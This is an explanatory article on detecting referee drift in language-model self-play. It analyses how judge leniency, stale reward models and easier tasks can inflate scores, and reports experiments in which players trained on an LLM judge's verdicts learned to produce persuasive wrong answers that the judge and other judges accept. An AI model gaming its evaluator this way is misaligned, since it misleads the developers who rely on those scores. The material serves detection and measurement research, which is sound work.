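# Detecting Referee Drift in Language Model Self-Play: Separating Real Gains from Judge-Relative Gains

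## Why a rising score in self-play can mislead

Self-play is a family of training methods in which a program improves by practising on games or exercises it produces itself, with little or no human instruction. It became well known through board games such as chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won, so a program can play itself millions of times and rely on every result. Language models can practise in much the same way on mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare a final answer with the right one or run the code. Open-ended work such as an essay, a summary or a piece of advice has no comparable check, so developers use a language model to judge the answers, and its verdicts become the reward for the model in training.

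The *player* is the model being trained (papers usually call it the policy). The *judge*, or referee, is the model whose scores or preferences serve as the reward, and it may be the same model in a second role. A *round* is one cycle of generating answers, judging them, and updating the player, the judge or both.

The rules of chess stay the same throughout self-play, but a judge can change because developers often retrain it between rounds. Even if they don't, training steers the player towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. The score can therefore rise while the answers get no better. A *real gain* is an improvement that shows on a measure not used to train or select the player or the judge. A *judge-relative gain* appears only under the training judge, or under judges with the same weaknesses.

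### One loop, step by step

In the loop that Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built at Meta and New York University, player and judge are one and the same model. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model with downloadable weights, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of how to grade an answer. Call the result M1. A round then goes like this:

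1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four candidate answers to each prompt.
3. M1 grades each of its own answers from 0 to 5, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The grades vary from one attempt to the next, so M1 grades every answer three times and the loop takes the average.
4. The highest-graded answer becomes the preferred one of a pair and the lowest-graded the rejected one. If the two grades are equal, the loop throws the pair away.
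5. Direct preference optimization updates M1 on these pairs (3,964 of them in the first round), and the updated model is M2.
6. M2 answers, grades itself and supplies 6,942 pairs for M3.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that raises the model's probability of producing the preferred answer and lowers its probability of producing the rejected one, both relative to a fixed reference model. The method needs no separate reward model (a network that predicts human preferences as a number), because the shift in the model's own probabilities serves as the reward.

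The update to M2 changes both the player and the judge, since they share every weight. When M2 grades its own answers, both the grader and the answers are new, so the average score is not comparable with the one M1 gave itself. Yuan and colleagues instead used GPT-4 as an outside judge, a fixed baseline and a small blind panel of people. They left open whether their loop could produce reward hacking, which means high reward without the intended quality.

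Newer loops update more components. In each iteration, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models in turn: a Challenger that sets the tasks, a Solver (the player) that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers.

### Scores and pairwise verdicts

Judges give verdicts in two main formats, both described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In scoring, the judge reads a single answer and gives it a number. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. The player's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that its answers win. Either format can also include a reference solution for the judge to consult.

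Zheng and colleagues expected scores to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. If the judge starts rating every answer half a point higher, all the scores rise but the pairwise verdicts stay the same.

Pairwise judging also has problems. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the preference in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging, compared with 9% under scoring. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found two judges whose average scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners when asked to choose, and on many questions they picked a different winner when they judged again. A change in the judge therefore probably distorts scores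 more than pairwise verdicts, while a player that picks up a style the judge favors probably distorts pairwise verdicts more.

### Four causes of a rising score

When the average score rises from one round to the next, the player may have improved, giving more accurate or more useful answers that an evaluator outside the self-play loop would also recognize as better. Three other things can produce the same rise.

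**The judge drifted.** *Referee drift* is a change in the judge's verdicts on identical items from one round or version to the next. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals to successive versions of the same judge models. Qwen 3.6 scored them about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did. A judge can also become stricter, which hides a real gain.

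**The player gamed the judge.** The judge's standards stay fixed, and the player learns to satisfy them without getting better. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example. The player was asked how many pictures three children drew in total, if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It laid out the steps neatly and correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times the player's size with no answer key, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Gaming raises the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because training makes fluent wrong answers more common if they earn reward.

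A self-play score can rise because the tasks got easier, which can happen whenever the loop writes its own tasks. If the task-writer drifts towards short, familiar questions, the player's score will rise even if the player has not changed. J-Zero pushes towards harder tasks by rewarding the Challenger more when the Solver's average score on a task is lower, and it penalises repetitive or malformed tasks. A Solver in that loop could improve steadily while its score fell. Similarly, the share of comparisons in which an outside judge preferred the Solver's answers to the Challenger's own attempts fell from 87.9% at first to roughly 66% later. Chu and colleagues attribute this decline to harder tasks, on which both models struggle.

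These causes can occur together. In a single round, the player may improve slightly, the judge may become more lenient, and the player may learn a few new tricks that exploit the judge. The average score combines all three effects.

### A stale judge has not drifted

A judge that stays fixed while the player changes can also become inaccurate, which makes it a *stale judge*. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the standard arrangement, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and the player trains to raise the reward model's score. All the compared answers came from the player as it was before this training began. As training goes on, the player writes answers unlike any the reward model has learned from, and the reward model becomes less accurate on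 them while the scores it gives keep rising.

The argument behind this is short. Let θ° be the reward-model settings that best fit human preferences on the starting player's answers, and θ* the settings that best fit them on the current player's answers. Write L(θ) for the prediction error on the current answers. Then

L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

simply because θ* is by definition the best available on those answers, and the two sides are typically equal only before the player has moved. Further human comparisons of the old answers do not help, since they give a better estimate of θ°, which is the wrong target. The trouble would vanish if some setting of the reward model matched human preferences everywhere. In practice none does, so a good fit on one kind of answer costs accuracy on another.

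Staleness and drift need different tests. Rescoring last month's answers can reveal drift, because a drifting judge will score some of them differently. A stale judge will give them the same scores as before, apart from the ordinary randomness of repeated judging, because its errors are on answers that did not exist last month. A check on old items can therefore miss staleness entirely.

The remedies for drift and staleness also conflict. Freezing the judge prevents drift but makes staleness more likely. Retraining it on recent answers reduces staleness, but each retraining can introduce drift. Ackermann and colleagues retrain without new human labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current player would be likely to write, but this still changes the judge for the next stage of training. Developers have good reason to accept a changing judge, since in J-Zero a version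 with a frozen judge kept pace for three iterations and then levelled off.

Staleness and gaming overlap, but either can occur without the other. Wang's judges accepted some wrong answers before training had changed the player at all, so they had exploitable weaknesses from the start. A stale judge may also score too low, giving no credit for a kind of good answer that is new to it.

### The cross-scoring table

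To separate changes in the player from changes in the judge, researchers can save a copy of both from every round and have every judge score every player on the same fixed set of tasks. Let S(p, j) be the average score that the judge from round j gives the player from round p. These scores form a grid with players as rows and judges as columns. The self-play loop produces only the diagonal scores, S(0,0), S(1,1), S(2,2) and so on, and both the player and the judge change at each step along the diagonal.

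Here is an invented example with two rounds and a ten-point scale:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Old player** | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| **New player** | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The loop's score rises by 1.4, from 6.0 to 7.4. Changing the player and the judge one at a time splits this gain into two parts. If the player changes first, the score rises by 0.5 under the old judge, then by another 0.9 when the judge changes. If the judge changes first, the old player's score rises by 0.8, and the new player then adds 0.6.

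| Order of change | Player's share | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|
| Player first | 6.5 − 6.0 = 0.5 | 7.4 − 6.5 = 0.9 |
| Judge first | 7.4 − 6.8 = 0.6 | 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8 |

The splits differ because the new judge is not equally generous to everyone. It adds 0.8 to the old player's answers and 0.9 to the new player's. That extra tenth of a point,

S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0) = 7.4 − 6.5 − 6.8 + 6.0 = 0.1,

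exists only when the new player meets the new judge, so it belongs to neither alone. Averaging the two orders gives 0.55 and 0.85, which is tidy but only a convention. Had the new judge added a flat 0.8 to everything, the order would not have mattered.

The extra tenth may appear because the new judge detects a real difference that the old one missed, or because its training favoured newer answers. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, retrain their reward model on pairs in which the updated player's answer counts as better than the previous player's answer to the same prompt. They discard the pairs on which the old reward model strongly disagrees, but no person checks the rest. A judge trained this way is likely to widen the gap between old and new players whether or not the new player is better, and the four numbers look the same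 in either case.

The player's share of the gain may not reflect real improvement either, because the 0.5 comes from the old judge, whose verdicts the new player trained on. If the player learned to argue more convincingly for 31, the gain appears in that cell. Using the new judge's column is only a limited remedy. In a self-rewarding loop the new judge is the new player, and elsewhere it usually descends from the old judge and may well inherit its blind spots. Adding a column for an unrelated judge is a stricter test, but it can also fail. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that wrong answers that fool one judge often fool judges from other model families. The table can therefore separate changes in the judge from changes in the player, but it can't show whether the player got better or only more persuasive.

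*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) used a grid of this kind for ordinary model comparison, crossing three players with several judges on mathematics problems. Gemini-3-flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge, and ranked first under all of them. This is reassuring for ranking clearly different models, but less so for self-play, where successive versions of one player may differ by much less than 9.6 points.

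Easier tasks can inflate the scores the loop reports, but not those in the table, which all come from one fixed set of tasks. If the loop in the invented example had reported 7.7 on that round's own prompts, compared with 7.4 in the table, the extra 0.3 would come from the prompts, or from chance if there were few of them.

### What each outside measure holds fixed

A *frozen reference judge*, which developers fix before training and use only to measure progress, keeps the standard of judgement constant. A *hidden answer key* is a correctness check that neither the judge nor the training process ever sees, and it keeps the right answer constant for tasks that have one. *Anchor items* are fixed answers, usually with human labels, that each new version of the judge scores again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that the player cannot change these items, so a lasting shift in their scores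 comes from the judge. A *comparison pool* is a fixed set of opponents or reference answers. It makes win rates from different rounds comparable, provided the judge of those comparisons also stays the same. A *human panel* replaces model judges with people and keeps the instructions and blinding fixed, though not the panelists' tastes. Some self-play loops include such a measure. *VeriFine* (2026), a self-improvement system for embodied reasoning, tracks the player on a fixed evaluation set, using a separate judge that can consult human-based references. If the training judge's reward keeps rising but performance on that set does not, the system treats this as a sign that the training judge needs work.

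## Theory: what a judge's scores can and cannot reveal

In the simplest model of a judge, the score it gives an answer is the answer's quality plus the judge's leniency:

score = quality + leniency

A self-play loop that logs only each round's average score records the sum and neither of its parts. Here are two invented histories of one loop, on a ten-point scale:

| Round | Logged score | History A: quality + leniency | History B: quality + leniency |
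|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 + 0 | 6.0 + 0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 + 0 | 6.0 + 0.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 + 0 | 6.0 + 1.4 |

In history A, the player improved by 1.4 points under an unchanging judge. In history B, the player did not improve, and the judge became more lenient by 1.4 points. Both histories produce the same log, so no analysis of the log can determine which happened. More rounds don't help, because each round adds one number to the log but two unknowns, the player's skill and the judge's leniency. Scoring more answers per round only measures the sum of the two more precisely.

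Statisticians call this an identification problem, because different states of the world produce exactly the same data. Solving it requires holding something fixed. Setting leniency to zero in round 0 is not enough, since that only chooses where the scale starts and is true of both histories. The histories differ in whether the judge's leniency stayed at zero, which has to be tested. One test is to have the round-2 judge score the round-0 answers again. Because the quality of those answers can't change, their average is 6.0 in history A and 7.4 in history B. Li proves a version of this for anchor items.

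Exam boards have long had the same problem with human markers. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, works with a standard model in which the chance of a high mark depends on

examinee's ability − task's difficulty − rater's severity

Uto notes that two exams can be put on one scale only if they partly overlap in at least two of three respects: examinees, tasks and raters. A loop that updates the player, writes new tasks and retrains the judge has no overlap. Training is meant to change the player, so the tasks and the judge have to provide the overlap.

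*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the choice of old answers to rescore can create the appearance of drift. In an extreme case adapted from that report, a rater whose behavior never changes gives marks of 1 or 2 so erratically that any answer is equally likely to get either mark the second time. If 90 of the rescored answers first got a 2 and 10 first got a 1, their average falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, and the rater seems to have become stricter. If instead 20 first got a 2 and 80 first got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to about 1.5, and the rater seems to have become more lenient.

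This mistake is easy to make in self-play because many loops save their highest-scored answers for training. Some of those answers scored high by luck, so as a group they will tend to score lower the second time, even under the same judge. The remedy is to have the old judge score the chosen answers again and to compare the new judge's scores with this second set.

### Origin, order and resolution

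A single number for leniency is too simple for a judge that weighs several qualities at once. Zhang and Yang model the score as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of the answer on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, w · z is the weighted sum, and b is an offset. An increasing function g turns the result into the reported score, so a higher sum never gets a lower score. A new version of the judge can differ in b, w or g.

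Suppose an invented judge rates accuracy and style, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and reports scores to one decimal place. The last three columns change one part of it at a time:

| Answer | Accuracy, style | Old judge | b raised by 0.5 | Weights swapped | g almost flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| B | 6, 8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| C | 9, 4 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
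| D | 1, 7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Average | | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

**A change in b moves the origin of the scale.** The average score shifts, but the answers stay in the same order. In the example every score rises by the same amount, but if g levels off near the top of the scale, good answers will gain less than middling ones. The reliable sign of a change in b is therefore an unchanged order rather than a constant gap between old and new scores. Developers can correct for this change by calibration, which means fitting a conversion from old scores to new ones.

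Swapping the weights drops C from first place to third, but the average stays at 6.0, so it doesn't reveal the reordering. The old scores can't be converted into new ones either. A and B both scored 6.8 under the old judge, but under the new judge one scores 6.2 and the other 7.2, so the new judge has to rescore the old answers.

Zhang and Yang prove that this happens whenever the direction of w changes, provided the answers are varied enough. The table illustrates the idea of the proof. B has 2 points less accuracy than A and 3 points more style, so the old judge scores them equally and the new judge scores B higher. If B were very slightly worse, the old judge would prefer A while the new one would still prefer B. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number only rescales the scores, without changing their order.

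When g becomes almost flat, the judge loses resolution. It now gives fluent nonsense (D) the same score as everything else, though the full-point rise in its average looks like leniency. The signs are scores clustered on one value and a large share of ties. Written comments can remain specific to each answer, because the failure occurs when the judge converts its assessment into a number. Zhang and Yang advise withholding such a judge, since calibrating a constant is pointless.

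Asking for a comparison instead of a score can sometimes recover the lost information. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers. Scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 left 59.8% of the pairs tied, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied and raised the effective rate of correct choices from 60.5% to 80.6%. The judge could evidently detect differences that did not appear in its scores. Comparison doesn't always help, because some other judges pick winners almost at random when the answers are close.

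Judges vary when they score the same answer twice, so some pairs will swap places even when the version hasn't changed, and only reversals beyond that level count as evidence. The model also assumes that z is the same for both versions, but Zhang and Yang found that new versions often cited different defects in the same text, so z probably changes too. We can't observe z or w directly, so the signs can show the kind of change but not which criterion gained weight.

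The same model also covers gaming the judge, with w, b and g all fixed. Suppose that training lowers the player's accuracy by 1 point and raises its style by 3 points. The old judge's score rises by 0.6 (−0.6 + 1.2). If the readers who matter weight accuracy at 0.9 and style at 0.1, the quality they care about falls by 0.6.

### What cancels in a comparison

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of pairwise choices, shows why uniform leniency leaves the verdicts unchanged. In this model the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j is

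P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and r is the underlying score. Put w · z + b in place of r, and the difference becomes

rᵢ − rⱼ = w · (zᵢ − zⱼ)

The offset b cancels because only differences in scores matter, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The offset can even vary by prompt, according to a proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), because both answers in a comparison share a prompt.

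The weights stay in the formula, so a change in w affects win rates in full. Under the old judge in the table, C leads B by 0.2 and wins 55% of their comparisons. With the weights swapped, C trails by 1.2 and wins 23%. Leniency towards one kind of answer, such as long ones, is a change in the weights, so it doesn't cancel either. Even a change that preserves the order can move a win rate. Doubling both of the old judge's weights would double C's lead over B and raise its share of wins from 55% to 60%, only because the judge had become more decisive.

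Because of this cancellation, comparisons don't determine where a reward model's zero lies. Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and give averages that differ by any amount. If a loop retrains its reward model on comparisons, a rise in average reward from one version to the next is therefore not evidence of improvement by itself. Developers can restore a common zero by subtracting the score that each reward model gives to a fixed reference answer for the same prompt, though a change in the weights would still distort the result.

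### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

Where answers are simply right or wrong, and the judge simply accepts or rejects, the theory becomes more exact. Zhou starts from three quantities: the player's accuracy a, the judge's false-positive rate F, and its false-negative rate M, which is the share of right answers that it rejects. The answers that pass are the right ones it accepts plus the wrong ones it accepts:

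pass rate = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F

Subtracting a from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

pass rate − a = (1 − a)F − aM

The gap between pass rate and accuracy grows when the judge accepts wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects right ones. Zhou's player began with an accuracy of 0.209. Its judge accepted 0.651 of the wrong answers and 0.964 of the right ones, so M, the share of right answers rejected, was 0.036. The pass rate should then be 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which is what Zhou measured. The gap was therefore 0.507 before any training on the judge's verdicts.

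Since F can't exceed 1 and M can't be negative, the gap is at most 1 − a, which is the same as saying that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, which reaches this limit exactly. A judge can overrate a player by at most 10 points if the player's accuracy is 90%, but by as much as 80 points if it is 20%. Loops that train on problems the player mostly fails are therefore the most exposed to overrating.

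The gap can also be negative. Lee and colleagues work through a judge with F = 0.3 and M = 0.1, which overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above. If a player's true accuracy rose past 75%, the judge would go from overrating it to underrating it, and its pass rate would rise by less than its accuracy.

Rearranging the formula shows how much less. Let J = 1 − M − F, the difference between the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

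pass rate = F + J × a

For Zhou's judge, J is 0.313, so a real 10-point gain in accuracy raises the pass rate by only 3.1 points. If the player instead learns to get another 10% of its wrong answers accepted, the pass rate at this starting point rises by 7.9 points, about two and a half times as much.

Because of the identification problem, a higher pass rate alone doesn't show whether accuracy improved or the judge began accepting more wrong answers. A rise from 0.716 to 0.80 could mean that accuracy rose from 21% to about 48% with the judge's error rates unchanged, or that the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to about 76% with accuracy unchanged.

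### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the error rates are known, the formula can run backwards:

a = (pass rate − F) / J

Lee and colleagues estimate F and M on a sample that people have labelled, then apply this correction to a larger set that only the judge has scored. The two sets can contain different proportions of right answers, but the judge must treat right and wrong answers the same way in both.

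Self-play violates that requirement because the player trains on the verdicts that determine F. After training, the pass rate in Zhou's main experiment was 93.8%. Correcting it with the starting error rates gives an accuracy of about 92%, but accuracy measured against the hidden answer key was 20%. The labels therefore have to come from the current player's answers, and developers have to collect new ones as the player changes.

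A judge's error rates can differ between players even when neither has trained against it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw pass rates from Mistral Large as judge put it 12.7 points behind, because J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, since dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch. A method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. Successive versions of one player may resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but the real differences between them are also likely to be smaller.

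Fiedler notes that the same formulas apply to win rates if *a* is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the player's answer.

### A judge that answers first

So far the judge reads an answer and decides whether it looks right. Zhou also analyses a judge that works out its own answer first, and accepts the player's only if the two match exactly. This judge can accept a wrong answer in only one way, which is to make the same mistake. Making one particular mistake can't be more likely than making any mistake, so

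false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on problems the player got wrong. Those are often the harder ones, so using the judge's overall accuracy may make the limit look lower than it is. In Zhou's experiments the judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 7%. A judge that solved only 30% would have a limit of 70%, which offers little protection.

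The bound assumes that the player's answer does not influence the judge's. If it does, the judge may copy the mistake, and its accuracy when working alone no longer applies. The bound can therefore also be used to detect when a judge is not working independently. Zhou instructed a judge to solve each problem itself before scoring, but left the player's answer in view and did not require the judge to write its own answer first. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times the limit, so it can't have been working independently. Requiring it to write its own answer before comparing cut the rate to 1.2%.

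An uninfluenced judge can still make the same mistakes as the player. If both models tend to wrongly get 31 when adding 5, 8 and 28, the judge will reach 31 independently and accept the player's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. In a self-rewarding loop the judge and the player are the same network, so the overlap is probably large. Training on these verdicts would also reward the player for exactly the mistakes it shares with the judge. The limit would still hold, but the false-positive rate could rise towards it.

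Making a panel of judges larger does not by itself solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concludes that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same result: 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Zhou argues that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, the panel will be too, under any voting rule where an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer. Making wrong answers more plausible therefore can't lower the panel's false-positive rate and will usually raise it.

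### Essays and advice

Much of this exactness is lost on open-ended tasks, where developers most need a model as judge. The independence bound requires an exact match, but two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence. A judge could write its own essay first, but it would then have to decide whether the player's essay was as good, and that decision is again open to persuasion. The right-hand side of the bound also has no clear meaning, because a judge's essay has no accuracy figure.

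The identity for the judge–truth gap still holds if people supply the labels by marking each piece of advice as acceptable or not, but "accuracy" then means agreement with those people. Lee and colleagues assume that human labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a much stronger assumption for essays than for arithmetic. A player could also learn to please the labellers without giving better advice, and that would count as a real gain under the formula.

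Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric before it reads the answer. In Zhang and Yang's terms, this would fix the weights w for that prompt, so a persuasive answer could not change them. The judge would still have to read the answer to score it on each criterion, so a player could still learn to make a weak argument look sound.

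## Experiments with a frozen judge and a hidden answer key

School arithmetic is a good test of a language model as a judge because nobody disputes the right answers. An experimenter can train a player on the judge's verdicts alone, as in a task with no answer key, such as essay writing, and use the arithmetic answer key only to measure whether the player improved.

### A rising pass rate and a flat accuracy

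Zhou did this with Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters that served as both player and judge. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer. A round went like this:

1. The player wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference solution. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
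3. The loop paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
4. Direct preference optimization trained the player to favour the accepted one.

To measure progress, Zhou gave the player 1,319 other GSM8K questions and compared its final number for each with the correct one. Zhou never included the answer key in a prompt or used it in training. Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds.

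| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers that the original judge accepts | 65% | 89% |

The player answered about one question in five correctly at both the start and the end, though the loop's own log would show a gain of 22 points.

The bottom row matters most for detecting drift. The judge shared its weights with the player, so it could have become more lenient during training. Marking both sets of answers with the original judge, frozen before training, removes that possibility. The frozen judge still accepted far more of the later wrong answers than of the earlier ones, so the player had learned to write wrong answers that this judge found more convincing.

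A developer who used that copy as a frozen reference judge would have seen the score climb and correctly ruled out drift. But the developer would have been wrong to conclude that the player had improved, because a player can also raise its score by gaming a frozen judge.

Zhou ran the same loop with exact-match correctness as the reward, to test whether preference training inflates a judge's scores whatever the reward, for instance by making answers tidier. The pass rate did not inflate, and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

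Using a larger model for both roles didn't help much. Zhou repeated the loop with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on a smaller sample of 128 questions. After training, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.53 for the largest model and between 0.61 and 0.64 for the others. The largest model accepted 92% of its own answers, while its accuracy fell from 42% to 39%.

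### Answers that fool other judges

Zhou also used models that took no part in training to mark the 4B player's answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Qwen3-14B, which has 3.5 times as many parameters as the player, accepted 77% of the errors that self-play had produced. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if every judge did, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its most conservative run.

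Some of this agreement was new. Zhou counted 255 wrong answers that all three judges accepted only after training, and for 117 of those no judge had accepted the player's earlier answer. The player trained against only one of the judges, so self-play seems to have led it to weaknesses that the judges share.

However, the original judge's false-positive rate rose by 24 points and Llama's by 9. A developer who tracked both would have seen them diverge, which is a useful warning sign even when both rates are rising.

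Wang found weaker transfer from Qwen judges to a Llama judge. Wrong answers were scored on a scale where 0 means the Llama judge is fooled no more than before training and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 for one player and −0.18 for the other. An unrelated judge will probably catch some gaming and miss some, and I know of no way to predict which it will catch.

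### Runs that do not inflate

Training on a judge's verdicts does not always produce this result. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both player and judge, using five seeds and 256 test questions. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points. In the other two, it fell by 5.5 and 1.2 points, but neither drop was statistically significant. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five runs.

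In the inflated runs, the false-positive rate also rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the two clean runs, the false-positive rate did not rise, and the length limit cut off 12% and 23% of answers. A Qwen judge that played no part in the training marked three of the runs. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62% and 64% on two inflated runs and fell to 31% on a clean one.

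All five runs used the same recipe, yet some were inflated and others were clean, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a method is safe. Answer length is also worth logging because it is easy to record and it separated the inflated runs from the clean ones here. It would not detect every case, though, since the answers that fooled Wang's judge were about as long as the others.

### Selection is enough

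A judge can be fooled even when no model is being trained. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, and judge its own programs. The answer key was a set of hidden unit tests, which run a program and check its output. With one candidate per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true one by 0.20. When the judge picked the program it rated highest of 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. With more candidates, the judge was more likely to see a broken program that looked right.

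Self-play loops routinely select in this way, for example when they take the highest-graded of four answers as the preferred one. Developers may also use a frozen reference judge to choose which saved version of the player to keep. The judge's score for that version is then no longer an independent measure, because the judge helped select it.

Freezing a judge has to include its prompt as well as its weights. On the same pool of programs and with the same weights, a Llama judge underrated the programs it selected by 0.106 under a strict prompt and overrated its selections by 0.722 under a more lenient one.

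A frozen judge's scores can hide a collapse as well as show a false gain. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) generated fresh answers from a coding model trained on a judge's verdicts. Of the new programs, 66.9% contained invalid Python, mostly because of stray closing brackets, compared with 0.4% in the original run. The judge, which was given a reference solution, accepted 61% of the invalid programs.

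The headline score hid nearly all of this because it measured the chance that the judge would accept at least one of 32 attempts. That chance fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. Allowing more attempts shrank the judge's measured gap between the damaged model and the base model, from 16 points with one attempt per problem to 0.7 points with 128. Unit tests on the same 128 attempts showed a gap of 15.9 points.

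Fetanat could not find the cause, which may have been a fault in loading the model files, so this is not evidence of gaming. It is still a good reason to report single-attempt scores and run a syntax check, which needs neither tests nor a judge.

### Stronger players and visible reasoning

Zhou's main result comes from a player whose accuracy stayed near 20% because the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format and the model's reasoning mode was switched off. The gap after training was 0.736. With chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before answering, the gap was only 0.086, partly because a more accurate player leaves less room for overrating. The 0.736 gap would therefore be a poor estimate for tasks that the player has nearly mastered.

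Does gaming disappear when players can reason? Wang's players wrote out their working, and the judges were separate models that stayed frozen throughout, so drift was impossible. These are the results for the smaller player, with half a billion parameters, after 150 training steps:

| Judge | Answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
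| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Across 12 pairings of player and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to be fooled less. The larger judge in each model family was also fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families. On a scale from 0 (no worse than at the start) to 1 (accepts every wrong answer), judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

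Wang also trained both players on the answer key. The larger one, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points, so the recipe could improve its accuracy, but training on the judges' verdicts had not. The smaller one showed no detectable gain even with the key, so its flat accuracy under the best judge proves little. Its drops under the weak judges are stronger evidence, because training on the key left its accuracy almost unchanged.

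These are tiny models by current standards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at Google DeepMind. The player was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which could reason privately at any length before writing its solution. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout. The tasks were competition mathematics problems, on which the player had plenty of room to improve.

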